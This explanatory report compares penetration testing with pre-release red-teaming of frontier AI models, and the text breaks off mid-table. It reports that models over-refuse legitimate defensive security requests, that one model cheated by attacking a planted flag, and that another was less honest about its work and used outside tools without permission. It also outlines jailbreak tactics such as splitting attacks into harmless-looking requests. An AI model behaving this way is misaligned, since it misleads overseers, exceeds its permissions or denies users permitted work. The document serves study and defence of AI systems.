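# Red-teaming AI models before release: how it differs from penetration testing, and what reporting the results to governments would add

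## What a penetration test is and why its results can be trusted

AI red-teaming is adversarial testing of an AI model, or of the product built on it, to find harmful abilities, weak safeguards or unwanted behaviour. The companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time) do it before release, and often invite outsiders to do it as well. The practice took its name and much of its vocabulary from computer security, which also has an older and more settled practice called penetration testing. A penetration tester makes an authorised attempt to break into a defined computer system, then lists the flaws to repair. Comparing the two practices can help governments and others judge what the results of AI red-teaming are worth.

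### The model and the product

Most frontier models are language models, which are very large statistical systems that developers train on text, code and images until they can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks with little help. After this first training, a model will attempt nearly any request, including one for help with a weapon. The version that customers use has several safeguards. The developer trains the model further to refuse certain requests and adds classifiers, which are separate AI systems that scan requests or answers and block those they classify as dangerous. The developer also limits who may use which functions and monitors use so that staff can notice a suspicious account and shut it off.

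A jailbreak is a prompting method that gets past a model's safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on a wide range of prohibited requests, while a narrow one works on only a few. The attacker writes to the model as any customer would and relies on the wording, without needing to break into the computers that run the model.

A tester can therefore attack either the bare model, without its safety guardrails, or the finished product. Feffer, Sinha and colleagues (2024), in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, examined six red-teaming exercises and found that expert testers mostly reached the model through an ordinary programming interface, though companies sometimes gave them versions without the guardrails. Testing the bare model shows what it can do, while testing the product shows how hard it is for an outsider to get the model to do it.

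### From contract to retest

*Technical Guide to Information Security Testing and Assessment* (Scarfone, Souppaya and colleagues, 2008), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), is still a serviceable account of penetration testing. It defines the practice as testing in which assessors mimic real attacks to find ways around the security features of an application, system or network, and divides it into planning, discovery, attack and reporting. Repairs and a second test follow.

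In an invented example, a hospital has built a website where patients look up an appointment by typing in a booking reference. It hires a testing firm before the site opens to the public.

Before testing starts, the testers need written authority, because breaking into a computer without permission is a crime in most countries. This authority comes from a document called the rules of engagement. The template from Scarfone and colleagues covers the people on both sides, the systems in scope, an "exclude list" of systems the testers must leave alone, the permitted hours and techniques, the handling of data, and the circumstances in which testing stops. The leader of the test team and the organisation's senior management sign the document. Our hospital puts the booking site and its database in scope. It excludes the ward systems, where a crash could hurt someone, and the servers of the company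 that sends its text-message reminders, which has not consented to testing. *Vulnerability and penetration testing*, the British government's guidance, requires a public service to get explicit consent from any supplier whose software it wants to include. The agreement with outside testers should also free them from liability for disruption and oblige them to stop at once if they cause any.

The testers then scan for machines that respond, list the services and program versions running on each, and compare them with databases of known flaws. They may work from outside the firewall, as strangers, or from behind it with an employee's level of access. This choice is somewhat like the one between testing the finished AI product and testing the bare model. Scanning software is fast, but it raises many false alarms and can only suggest that a flaw exists. At the hospital, the server software is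 up to date, but the scanner flags the appointment page because certain punctuation in the reference box produces a database error.

The tester confirms the flaw by exploiting it. The site builds its database query by pasting in whatever the visitor typed, without checking it. The tester types a reference followed by a few words of database language, and the page displays every appointment in the hospital that week, with names. Security people call this SQL injection, after the language that most databases use, and Scarfone and colleagues list it under insufficient validation of input. The tester copies a few lines as proof, records the time and the exact input, then looks for what else the flaw allows and finds that it also allows changes to bookings. Testers normally go back from attack to discovery in this way, since most tests look for combinations of flaws that together give more access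 than any one of them. The tester also telephones the hospital that afternoon. In *How to do penetration tests*, the British ministry MHCLG asks the lead tester to raise critical flaws immediately and suggests a meeting at the end of each day.

The testers then write a report that explains in plain language how severe each weakness is and how easily an attacker could use it, and gives the technical staff enough detail to act. Scarfone and colleagues want the report to also include the root cause, because a flaw often points to a weakness in how an organisation works. Here the cause is that one programmer wrote the query by hand and no colleague reviewed it. The same programmer wrote two other pages with the same hole.

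The repair takes a few lines of code that make the database treat anything a visitor types as data, never as a command. The hospital's staff try the change on a copy of the site first, since a fix can break something else, and then install it. Scarfone and colleagues say testers can confirm a repair only by repeating the original test exactly, so the testers return and enter the same characters in the same box. The page shows that no such booking exists. They repeat the test on the other two pages, and the hospital closes the item.

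### The red team and its enemy

Unlike a penetration test, which starts from a system, a cyber red-team exercise starts from an adversary. The team picks a particular kind of attacker, works out that attacker's goals, resources and habits, and imitates them. A red team imitating a gang of extortionists might ignore the hospital's website and instead phone the help desk, pose as a hurried consultant and ask for a new password. The hospital would then learn whether such a gang could reach the patient records and whether anyone would notice. Some financial regulators require banks to undergo such exercises.

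Penetration testing and red-teaming overlap in practice, since penetration testers can also trick staff and measure how quickly defenders respond. But their purposes differ enough to matter. Feffer and colleagues cite older security literature that insists red-teaming "is not an audit", because people who think they are being audited will share less about possible weaknesses.

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in "red team" to a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. By the 1960s, the US military was using "red team" for the side that played the Soviet Union.

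### Records, classes, scores and disclosure

Suppose the faulty page belonged to a booking package that two hundred clinics had bought. The finding would then concern people who never signed the rules of engagement. Publishing it would show criminals how to get into two hundred databases, but telling only the testers' client would leave the other clinics exposed. The profession therefore uses coordinated disclosure, in which the finder reports the flaw privately to the software's owner, the owner gets an agreed time to repair it, and publication follows so that users know they must install the repair. If the finder cannot reach the owner, or several companies are involved, a coordinator can help. The best-known coordinator is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University. CERT/CC's *What is CVE*, an older page of instructions, directs finders to a report form or to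 encrypted email.

A published flaw normally receives an entry in a public catalogue called Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE). The CVE Program's *About CVE* explains that each vulnerability has one record, so that professionals can be sure they are discussing the same problem. More than 400 partner organisations in 40 countries can assign the numbers, according to the CVE Program. A second catalogue, the Common Weakness Enumeration (CWE), sorts flaws into classes. SQL injection is a class, while the hole in these versions of this booking package is a single vulnerability. The distinction is useful because a vendor can fix a single vulnerability with a patch, but addressing a class requires better habits among programmers everywhere.

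The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates the severity of a flaw from 0 to 10, based on the flaw's features. In current versions, 7.0 to 8.9 is high and 9.0 or above is critical. A flaw that lets any visitor read and alter every booking would score near the top. *Vulnerability Metrics*, a page of the US National Vulnerability Database, states that CVSS "is not a measure of risk". The database's staff score only a flaw's innate characteristics, so the score doesn't reflect whether criminals are already exploiting the flaw or whether a given clinic has the page online. If a vendor withholds details, the staff assume the worst case, and they give a flaw 10.0 if the vendor has published nothing about it.

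The limits of scoring have become more pressing this year. *100.000 CVEs* (Cornelißen, 2026) reports that the security company VulnCheck had counted 100,222 CVE records for 2026 by 13 November. Another count stood at 97,664 the next morning, compared with 48,150 for all of 2025. Josh Bressers of VulnCheck attributes most of the growth to people searching for flaws with AI. The share of flaws that attackers exploit has stayed at about 1.4 percent, so a security team that works down the list by score will spend much of its time on flaws nobody exploits. *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000* (Abdullahi, 2026) therefore recommends that teams also consider evidence of exploitation, the exposure of the machine and the damage to the business. The catalogue still gives everyone a common name for each flaw, but ranking flaws by score has become less useful.

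### Five conditions

The hospital could act on the results of its penetration test because the test had five properties. The list and its order are this report's own, and no security standard sets them out in this form.

Both sides agreed on which machines belonged to the test, and a reader of the report can see from the exclude list which ones the testers never touched.

The test had a definition of failure, so nobody at the hospital had to debate whether a stranger should be able to read the appointment list. More generally, a CVE record requires an effect on confidentiality (the secrecy of data), integrity (its correctness) or availability (the running of the service). An odd result that affects none of these does not count as a vulnerability.

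The hospital could check the findings itself, because a programmer could type the recorded input the next morning and see the same list. Some software flaws are harder to reproduce. A race condition, for example, gives an attacker an opening only during the moment when a program holds special privileges, and a tester may need many attempts to exploit it. But the cause is still in the code, where a second person can find it.

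The flaws were repairable, and a retest could confirm the repair. This is true of most software flaws, but *From Firewalls to Frontiers* (Sinha, Grimes and colleagues, 2025) gives two exceptions: Spectre, a class of weaknesses in modern processors that engineers generally cannot patch, and the Border Gateway Protocol, an insecure method of routing internet traffic that is too entrenched to replace. In such cases engineers block the known attacks where they can, make new ones harder and put other defences around the weak part.

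The last condition is that the target does not react to being tested. The booking site runs the same code for a tester as for a thief. But Scarfone and colleagues warn that administrators who know a test is coming sometimes tighten their settings and loosen them again afterwards, so the report no longer describes the system in use. They recommend giving no advance notice, and mention that many organisations add occasional unannounced tests. This works because the reaction comes from staff, whom managers can leave unaware of the test, rather than from the software.

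With all five in place, a successful attack is about as firm as evidence gets in this field. An unsuccessful one is much weaker evidence, because a penetration test cannot prove that a system has no flaws. It covers the system only as it was at the time, and the next update may introduce a new flaw. Attackers can also keep trying long after the testers' fixed hours run out. If the testers worked on a copy of the system, small differences from the original may have hidden something. The testers' tools may also be wrong for the threat. CSET's *AI Red-Teaming Design*, from a research centre at Georgetown University, uses the example of a bank whose red team carries lockpicks, which are good for testing doors but a handicap for anyone trying to win the confidence of the staff. If the tools do not match the bank's real worries, the bank may be falsely reassured. The hospital's clean retest means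 only that three pages no longer leak in one particular way, so a manager would be wrong to read it as proof that the site is secure.

Outsiders also rely on the standing of the testers. In *CHECK penetration testing*, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre describes the scheme it runs to set standards for tests of government departments, public bodies and critical infrastructure. Such a scheme gives a minister some reason to believe that the testers were competent, but it cannot widen the scope of the test.

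### Is AI red-teaming a branch of the same trade?

AI red-teaming has no routine as settled as that of penetration testing. CSET's *How to Improve AI Red-Teaming* describes red-teaming as a relatively mature practice in security but a less clearly defined one in AI, and Feffer and colleagues found no standard procedure for reporting AI red-teaming results. People disagree about whether AI testers should fill the gap by joining the security profession.

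Sinha and colleagues, most of them at Carnegie Mellon, regard AI red-teaming as a "domain-specific evolution" of cyber red-teaming, meaning a specialised branch of it. They argue that a real attacker takes the easiest way into a product, whether through the model or the software around it, so a team that tests only one of these fails to imitate a real attack. They also argue that security already has rules of engagement, disclosure procedures and shared tools, and that extending these takes less work than inventing them again. The security profession has also absorbed large changes before, including the internet and cloud computing.

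As evidence of a gap, they compare which stages of an engagement appear in 99 papers on AI red teams and 69 on cyber red teams, drawing on a review by largely the same group. All the AI papers described an attack on an AI component. None reported pre-engagement work (settling scope and rules), scanning, vulnerability analysis or the exploitation of ordinary software. The cyber papers covered more of the stages, but none described a team exploiting an AI component.

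The count is less decisive than it looks. A paper about AI red-teaming will nearly always attack an AI component, because that is why it is called AI red-teaming. Papers are also an incomplete record of engagements, since a company may agree a scope with its testers and never write about it. Feffer and colleagues acknowledge this limit in their own case studies, which rely on what companies chose to disclose. The figures do support a narrower claim, that two research communities work on related problems and rarely do each other's work.

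Researchers found a way to extract training data from a language model and reported it to OpenAI, which patched it. Google later released models with the same vulnerability. Sinha and colleagues think better coordination might have prevented this. CERT/CC and the CVE catalogue exist to provide that kind of coordination.

People on the other side hold that AI systems and software are fundamentally different. According to Sinha and colleagues, they want separate centres to coordinate the disclosure of AI flaws and separate bounty programmes, with their own rules, to reward those who find them. They fear that adopting cybersecurity's practices would impose the wrong structure on a field that is still changing fast. CSET's *What Does AI Red-Teaming Actually Mean* similarly reports that some experts find attacking a model with prompts more like stress-testing software than traditional cyber red-teaming.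 Majumdar and colleagues, who don't fully belong to either camp, want AI teams to draw on security's decades of experience, but complain that both professions have narrowed red-teaming from questioning a plan before anyone builds it to looking for faults in the finished product.

Sinha and colleagues reply that even if the systems differ in kind, their vulnerabilities do not, and they again point out that attackers take the easiest path. That is a good argument for mixed teams, but it does not obviously extend to institutions, because a person could accept mixed teams and still want a separate disclosure centre for flaws that behave differently. They grant that many flaws do behave differently. Numerous well-known weaknesses of AI systems have no known fix, and more than a decade of work on images doctored to fool image classifiers has brought little progress. As precedents, they cite Spectre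 and the routing protocol, which security practitioners have learned to live with. They propose to record an unpatchable AI weakness as a class, as CWE does, and each working form of attack as a separate vulnerability, as CVE does. But Spectre is an exception, since most software flaws can be fixed with a small change to the code. If unpatchable flaws turn out to be the norm for AI models, the same catalogue could still list them, but users could no longer take an entry as a sign that a fix is coming.

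## How a frontier model is red-teamed before release

At least four different jobs are called AI red-teaming, so whether it belongs to the security profession depends partly on which of them the testers do.

| Job | Question | What the testers work on | Usual testers | Form of the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability test | What could the model do with its safeguards off? | The model with safeguards removed or reduced | Subject experts, government bodies, automated exams | Scores, ratings of uplift, a verdict against a threshold |
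| Safeguard test | How hard is it to get prohibited help? | The product as customers will receive it | Jailbreak specialists, bounty hunters, automated attackers | Jailbreaks found, with the attempts and hours spent |
| Behaviour test | What does the model do of its own accord? | The trained model in a simulated job, often without the monitoring that would surround it in use | Mostly the developer's staff, helped by other AI models | Rates of misconduct, usually beside those of an earlier model |
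| Security test | Can an intruder reach the developer's systems? | The computers that store and run the model | Security staff and penetration testers | A list of flaws to repair |

Uplift means how much further a model takes an attacker than the tools and information already available.

The same hacking task can be used in several of these jobs. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, its published account of the models and their tests, includes a test built on flaws in the Firefox browser that later versions have fixed. The model gets a collection of recorded crashes and has to turn one of them into an attack that copies a secret file. For the capability test, Anthropic ran Mythos 5 with its safeguards off, and the model produced a working attack in 221 of 250 attempts (88.4 percent), compared with 8.8 percent for an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. The test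 left out some of the browser's normal defences, so the result measures skill at one stage of an attack and is weaker evidence of the danger to people browsing at home. For the safeguard test, outside firms gave similar tasks to a model with the new safeguards on, and one firm got it to produce the Firefox attack after days of work.

A behaviour test can also use hacking exercises, for example to see whether a model cheats. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a test that used the hardest problems from a set of exercises in which the model must capture a hidden piece of text, called a flag. Staff planted a second flag in the testing equipment itself, where a model would look only if it was cheating. Neither of the two models discussed here was asked to cheat. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, mounted a substantial attack on the planted flag in 55.4 percent of runs at its highest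 reasoning setting. GPT-6 Astra never did, and it solved the assigned problem 1.3 percent of the time. OpenAI adds that a rate of zero on two planted targets is limited evidence about other work. A separate problem is that models may notice they are being tested.

Security testing of the developer's own systems is the part of this work that most resembles penetration testing. It mainly checks how well the developer protects the model's weights, the file of numbers that makes up the trained model. A thief who copies the weights can run the model without its classifiers, which makes the safeguard tests irrelevant. Anthropic concedes that a sophisticated, well-funded state that made a determined attempt could have a significant chance of accessing Mythos 5's biological abilities without safeguards, for instance by stealing the weights. OpenAI now encrypts the saved copies of Astra, limits who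 can open them and isolates the model more strictly. It tightened these controls after a security incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

The version of the model matters because a refusal is the desired result in a safeguard test, but in a capability test it hides what the model would have done for somebody who got past the refusal. Anthropic therefore tests capabilities on a "helpful-only" version, from which it has removed the training to refuse. Even that version considered refusing or holding back on a small fraction of the biology tasks, though the company thinks this happened too rarely to change its conclusions.

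### Choosing the threats

The Mythos and Fable release of June 2026 is a good example of a whole red-teaming campaign because Anthropic released one model in two forms. Fable 5 is for the general public and has extra safeguards on cybersecurity and biology. Mythos 5 has the same weights with the relevant safeguards lifted, and is available only to a few vetted partners. Most capability results therefore concern Mythos 5, and most safeguard results concern Fable 5.

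A red-teaming campaign starts from a list of threats that the developer wrote beforehand. Anthropic's list covers help with known chemical and biological weapons, help with new ones, cyberattacks, the automation of AI research, and a model that acts against its operators' wishes. Each threat has a threshold. A model crosses the one for known weapons if it significantly helps people with a basic technical education, such as an undergraduate science degree. It crosses the one for new weapons if it can stand in for the scarce specialists whom a well-funded team would otherwise have to recruit. Anthropic divides cyber risk into two tiers, and a model enters the upper one when it can run whole operations by itself and invent new methods of attack. The company says it looks at help throughout long, multi-step projects, in which a single dangerous answer would be of little use.

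OpenAI has a different list with different thresholds, and it can act on them well before a release. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported in August that, after internal tests, the company could not rule out "critical" cyber ability in Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety testing and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements. When it released Astra in September, it classed the model as critical outright.

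### What the testers can reach

Developers save copies of a model, called snapshots or checkpoints, throughout training, and a tester may get an early copy or the final one. Testers also get different levels of access. At the lowest level, they type into the product as a customer would. With more access, they use a programming interface to a version with reduced safeguards. The deepest access includes the model's internals, such as its weights or the numbers it computes while running.

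In the Fable campaign, Anthropic gave some outside evaluators a version without the training to refuse (a "helpful-only" version), some a version with it, and some both. Expert panels in biology and chemistry used an early helpful-only snapshot with web search and research tools. Anthropic did not compare that snapshot directly with the final model, but expects the two to have broadly similar dangerous abilities. Anthropic's researchers also searched the model's internal computations for signs that they represented an action as breaking a rule when the model's written reasoning did not mention this.

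Participants in the jailbreak bounty programme had less access than a paying customer would. They worked through a competition website, so they could not automate attacks with their own programs, and they could not rewind a conversation after the safeguards had blocked it. Anthropic lists both restrictions among its caveats. They are quite serious, because a criminal could avoid both by paying for access.

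### Experts with and without the model

Testing for biological and chemical risks requires people who can tell a workable plan from one that only sounds plausible. Anthropic used internal specialists, a panel from the consulting firm Deloitte, and several small trials. In one trial, five teams of three (a PhD biologist, an operations expert and someone experienced with language models) worked through a catastrophic scenario. In a chemistry trial, seven PhD chemists had access to the model and three had only the internet, and outside experts graded the results. The group with the model did significantly better. But with only three people in the internet group, one unusually good or bad chemist could have changed the result a lot.

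In the exercise that worried Anthropic most, six biologists, each paired with an expert in using language models, had 16 hours to design a way to protect a crop against an imaginary engineered disease. Three specialized in plant disease and three were general microbiologists. Two of the three generalist teams beat all three specialist teams on both scientific quality and feasibility. The graders estimated that the plans would have taken an average of 72.5 working days without AI.

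All six teams had the model, however, so the time saved is the graders' estimate, not a comparison with a team that worked without it. The ranking is stronger evidence, though it comes from six teams and one problem. It suggests that specialist knowledge made little difference once every team had the model, which is close to the condition that defines the threshold for new weapons. Using a beneficial task also let Anthropic measure the relevant skill without having anyone design a weapon.

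Results like these depend on elicitation, the effort testers put into drawing out a model's full ability. Anthropic found that getting the best scientific work from Mythos 5 took expertise in the science, expertise in using models and often several rounds of revision. Elicitation can also be as simple as telling the model to continue. In a test on flaws in the software Chrome uses to run web programs, an automatic message did this whenever the model stopped early, and the model's average rose from 10.44 to 10.75 steps of a 16-step attack. That gain is small, but a tester with a week and an unskilled team could miss a much larger one and report the model as less able than it is.

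Automated exams substitute for experts where experts are too few or too slow. On a set of virology questions with images, Mythos 5 scored 0.56, against an expert average of 0.221. Such exams are easy to repeat on every snapshot of a model, though a high score is more direct evidence of knowledge than of the ability to complete a project.

### Automated attackers and paid outsiders

For the safeguard tests, Anthropic wrote a series of offensive cyber tasks, choosing ones that its older models could usually complete. If Fable 5 failed at a task, the safeguards were the likely reason, because the model was certainly capable enough. For these tasks, the company used an AI attacker built from a helpful-only version of Claude Opus 4.7. The attacker could keep trying for up to 400 turns and, unlike the bounty hunters, could go back and try again after a block. For other kinds of harm, policy staff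 wrote a character with aims and tactics, and a Claude model played that character in conversation with the model being tested.

An automated attacker tends to find familiar kinds of weakness. Developers also train their models on its attacks, so a good score may only mean that the model has learnt to resist that attacker. OpenAI therefore keeps some attackers' output out of training, and one such attacker produced half the prompts in its fixed jailbreak tests. In a harder version, the attacker adapts over several turns, and the model passes only if it gives no unsafe help in any of a set number of attempts.

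Outside testers bring habits that the developer's staff lack. Anthropic described outside testers' work on the cyber safeguards in the following account. UK AISI is the AI Security Institute, a British government body that tests frontier models, and Gray Swan is a company that runs jailbreak competitions.

| Testers | What they attacked | Effort reported |
|---|---|---|
| UK AISI | The launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | A few hours, then about two more days, and still going at release |
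| Public bounty, run with Gray Swan | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | About 100,000 attempts, on the order of 1,000 hours |
| Private bounty, run with Gray Swan | Fable 5 | 2,000 submissions |
| Trajectory Labs | Opus 4.8 with similar safeguards | Five days adapting one attack to the launch version, roughly five on another technique |
| 10a Labs | The cyber classifiers, on one task | About 20 hours |
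| An unnamed partner | The launch version of Fable 5's safeguards | Single requests, with 30 publicly known jailbreaks |

Testers made by far the most attempts against Opus 4.8, which stood in for the model being released. Its safeguards were nearly the same, but one component reads a model's internal computations and has to be trained separately for each model, so Anthropic calls the two systems similar but not identical. The 100,000 attempts also represent less testing than the count suggests, because they took 1,000 hours in total, or an average of 36 seconds each. Anthropic expects the safeguards to hold for several days of continuous attack by top experts, and the longest engagements in the table lasted about that long. Tests of that length can check this expectation, but they would not show what a patient group could do in two months.

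### Grading the outputs

The next step is to decide whether each output counts as dangerous. In cybersecurity, a program can often do this. In the Chrome test, a program checks whether the model has reached each step, then repeats the attack with the contents of memory in a different order so that the model cannot pass by hard-coding a memory address it has seen.

In biology, by contrast, Anthropic could not check in a laboratory before launch whether the designs would work, so human graders scored the plans on paper. Even a numerical score can need interpretation. On one long virology task, the company treats anything above 0.80 as notable. Mythos Preview, its previous most capable model, had scored 0.81, while the newer Mythos 5 scored 0.77. Anthropic read the newer model's answers, found that they were shorter and lacked small steps that the marking scheme rewards, and concluded that the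 model's ability had not declined. That interpretation is sensible and cautious. But a developer could use the same discretion to explain away a score that was too high, and a reader who saw only the score could not tell whether the developer had interpreted it cautiously or explained it away.

### From findings to a decision

Findings from a penetration test lead to repairs, whereas those from the Fable campaign first determined which safeguards Anthropic would build. Anthropic decided to add blocking because of the cyber results, even though it placed Mythos 5 in the lower of its two risk tiers. A small detector screens all traffic by reading the model's internal computations and passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which helps decide whether to block it. Anthropic trained this second model on examples of forbidden exchanges, then added attacks from its automated red-teamers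 in several rounds. In most of Anthropic's own apps, a blocked request goes to Opus 4.8, which is weaker at hacking, and the user gets a notice of the switch.

To launch sooner, the company made the blocking broad and put off making it more precise. This also hinders security professionals. In a later framework for jailbreaks, Anthropic lists penetration testing, red-teaming and bug bounties among the high-risk activities it expects Fable 5 to block, because the model cannot easily distinguish an authorised tester from an attacker. The hospital's testing firm would have to use another model.

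The retest comes next. OpenAI runs regression tests, which repeat the jailbreaks found in earlier rounds, and then uses its newest automated attackers. In the Fable campaign, Trajectory Labs did something like a retest when it transferred an attack from an earlier version of the safeguards to the launch version. The attack eventually worked, but the changes had delayed the attackers by five days.

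At Anthropic, subject experts write up the evidence, colleagues comment on it, and an executive called the Responsible Scaling Officer decides what it means for the company's estimate of risk. For Mythos 5, the hard question was whether it reached the threshold for new biological weapons. The crop exercise suggested that it might, but reviewers also found that the model seldom had a truly new idea and would carry out plans even after detecting flaws in them. The company decided that Mythos 5 fell short of the threshold, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models, and put new classifiers on advanced biology in Fable 5 anyway. Falling below the threshold therefore did not mean that Anthropic considered the model safe to release as it was. A government told only the verdict would not learn about the doubts or the added classifiers.

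Internal use of a model can now depend on test results too, because an AI agent with access to a developer's systems can do damage long before any customer sees it. OpenAI now requires a model of Astra's class to pass a set of behaviour tests before its own staff may use it, and then restricts its use inside the company for a period.

### What government testers receive, and when

The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, tests models under voluntary agreements with developers. SecureWorld's *Major U.S. AI Labs Now Subject to Pre-Release Government Security Reviews* (2026) reported in May that CAISI had completed more than 40 assessments, some on unreleased models. Developers sometimes provide versions with reduced guardrails so that CAISI can look for national security risks. Its testers have also attacked safeguards, and earlier work with Anthropic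 uncovered bypasses that the company then patched.

Anthropic gave UK AISI early checkpoints of Mythos 5 for capability testing and, at a different time, the launch version of Fable 5's protections for safeguard testing. The institute tested the Mythos 5 checkpoints on simulated computer networks. The model took over a small company network from start to finish in six of ten attempts, but failed to complete a simulated industrial control system. These scores could overstate the model's ability because the networks had no human defenders, or understate it because, the institute thought, a larger computing allowance would probably have improved the results. The institute's staff described their safeguard findings as interim results from a shortened testing period, and Anthropic released the product while they were still working.

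Outside testers have sometimes started earlier. For GPT-4o in 2024, OpenAI used more than 100 outside red-teamers in four phases between early March and late June, starting with ten people testing an early checkpoint. Testers used the full phone app only in the last phase. Starting early gives testers more time, but on an unfinished model, and waiting for the final product leaves them hardly any time. An early copy is adequate for testing capabilities if the model's abilities don't change much afterwards, but it isn't really adequate for testing safeguards, because the classifiers are often among the last parts the developer finalizes.

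### What has become standard since 2024

The published record used to be much thinner. In 2024, Feffer and colleagues examined six exercises, which covered Microsoft's Bing Chat, OpenAI's GPT-4, DeepMind's Gopher, two early versions of Claude and a public event at the hacker conference DEF CON. The exercises had little in common. One tested specifically for risks to national security, while others tested for "harmful" behaviour in general. Some organisations did a single round, and others used each round to choose targets for the next.

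The testers were hand-picked experts, crowds of paid workers or conference-goers, or other language models. Crowds had limited time, and some members kept returning to the same kind of harm because it was easy to produce. Vague instructions, which developers had hoped would lead people to try many kinds of harm, had nearly the opposite effect under time pressure, and subjects that took longer to attack may have gone untested. Expert panels avoid some of this but have their own preferences about what is worth attacking.

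Organisers published examples of the harmful behaviour testers found in only three of the six exercises, and in one of those they released all 38,961 attacks. Some of this secrecy was reasonable, since the organisers of the national-security work judged its details too sensitive to publish. But without published examples, outsiders could not tell a thorough exercise from a perfunctory one. Feffer and colleagues concluded that offering red-teaming as the answer to every worry about AI "verges on security theater", and drew up a list of questions for organisers, such as which version the testers attacked, how long they had and who would see the report.

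The Fable system card answers many of those questions. Large developers now publish such cards with their major releases, along with thresholds written in advance. Some tests are also available to everyone. For example, Anthropic and OpenAI both use collections of attacks from Gray Swan. Readers can usually find out what kind of test produced a number.

Red-teaming results are hard to compare. Anthropic's upper cyber tier and OpenAI's critical level are defined differently, so it means little that Astra reached one and Mythos 5 did not reach the other. OpenAI warns that scores from its earlier cards are generally not comparable with the new ones, because the questions and graders have changed. UK AISI cautioned that the hours it spent on Fable 5 do not measure how that model's safeguards compare with another's. In 2025 Majumdar and colleagues still saw no consensus on scope, structure or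 criteria, and added that most testing is in English. Anthropic now tests ordinary harmful requests in seven languages, though no rule requires it.

### A release that testing stopped

Two decisions in 2026 give some evidence that testing can affect whether a company releases a model. In April, Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general release because its abilities had grown so much, and offered it only to partners doing defensive security work. In September, OpenAI cancelled a model.

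The model was GPT-6.1 Astra, which OpenAI had planned to put into ChatGPT and its programming tool Codex in October. The Wall Street Journal broke the story on 28 September, and Reuters relayed it. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that the model was better than its predecessors at writing and at finishing difficult tasks without help. But Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said it had become less honest in telling users what it had and hadn't done. She said it was also more likely to press ahead without asking permission, sometimes turning to outside tools and services even where this might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that OpenAI confirmed the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety.

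OpenAI's own researchers ran these tests, which compared the model's behaviour with that of the previous model and did not require anyone to break through a defence. OpenAI gave up a more capable product weeks before its launch, so it is hard to dismiss the tests as a formality. Zeff calls the case rare, however, and outsiders know what went wrong because an executive agreed to an interview. They have no comparable way of learning how often a developer saw a similar result and released the model anyway.

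## What counts as a failure when the harm falls on outsiders

OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short of a standard OpenAI had set for itself. The hospital needed no such standard, because a stranger reading its appointment list was plainly a failure. A safeguard test instead checks whether an ordinary customer can use a model to hurt somebody. If the model writes ransomware for a paying customer, it has failed, even though it did what the customer asked, as its developer built it to do. No intruder has entered the developer's computers, no data has leaked and the service is still running, so nothing qualifies for a CVE record.

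Sinha and colleagues want AI red-teaming to join the security profession, but they accept that the harm is different. Traditional red teams mostly worry about damage to an organisation, such as lost money or reputation, whereas people can use an AI model to damage systems that belong to others. This makes it harder to agree on a boundary and define failure, which are the first two conditions of an informative test.

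A developer can list the model versions and classifiers in scope as easily as the hospital listed its machines. But the harm happens later, in a network or laboratory that was never part of the test, and it may not be visible in any one conversation. *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models* (Linder, Segal and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attacker can split an attack into many small requests that each look harmless, citing the GTG-1002 espionage campaign of 2025 as an example. A tester who graded those requests one at a time might pass them all. The developer and the tester therefore have to agree whether they are testing single answers, whole conversations or everything an account does in a month.

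### Why a written rule is not enough

Developers can define failure by writing down what the model must never do. Majumdar and colleagues want them to do this at the very start of a project, and the large developers train their models from written policies. Someone still has to judge which answers break a rule, such as which ones count as helping with a cyberattack.

Suppose a programmer at the firm that makes the hospital's booking package gives a model the code for the appointment page and asks it to repair any security flaws. The model finds the input box whose contents the code never checks, explains the danger and rewrites the line. Then a thief who has obtained the same code asks the model to find flaws so he can attack the clinics that use it. Both need to know where the flaw is and why it is a flaw. A rule that allowed repairs but forbade searches would not stop the thief, because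 he could ask for a repair and compare the new line with the old one. Anthropic acknowledges that attackers already do something like this with published patches.

If the model asked what the answer was for, the thief would lie. Linder and colleagues conclude that nobody can reliably infer a user's intent from the request alone. They also show that wording easily misleads a model. Three frontier models refused one request but complied with another that asked for the same actions after a different preamble.

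Honest users may not gain much by explaining themselves either. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,390 legitimate requests from an American competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. The models refused 21.8 percent of requests in which students mentioned their authority, for example by saying they were on the defending team, and 11.6 percent of the others. When the researchers reworded the same requests to leave out the mention, refusals fell to 13.7 percent, so the mention itself, rather than what the students were asking for, seems to explain most of the gap. The researchers suspect that the models had learnt to associate such statements with jailbreaks. The three models date from 2024, so the rates are out of date, but a model still cannot check a claim of authority made only in text.

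Linder and colleagues prefer to judge a request by its technical content. When a model scans somebody's private code, looking for typing errors contributes nothing to an attack, and looking for common security holes contributes a little. Writing a program that exploits the holes is the main technical work, and a model that also finds targets and runs the program against them has done nearly everything. A developer could have its model refuse to write or run such programs and still help the programmer, but the thief would still get his list of holes, and penetration testers, who write these programs for a living, would be shut out. The framework doesn't say where to draw the line, because that depends on how much risk an organisation will tolerate, so a specification can record a developer's choice but can't show that it was right. Labelling requests also takes judgement. The experts who did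 it mostly agreed on how much a request contributes to an attack, but their estimates of how often legitimate users make it were highly subjective.

### Where Anthropic drew its lines

Anthropic has published an unusually detailed account of its choice for Fable 5. The company regards all security skills as dual use, meaning they can help both attackers and defenders, and it sorts requests into four categories.

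| Category | Examples | Intended treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water supplies, removal of stolen data | Block |
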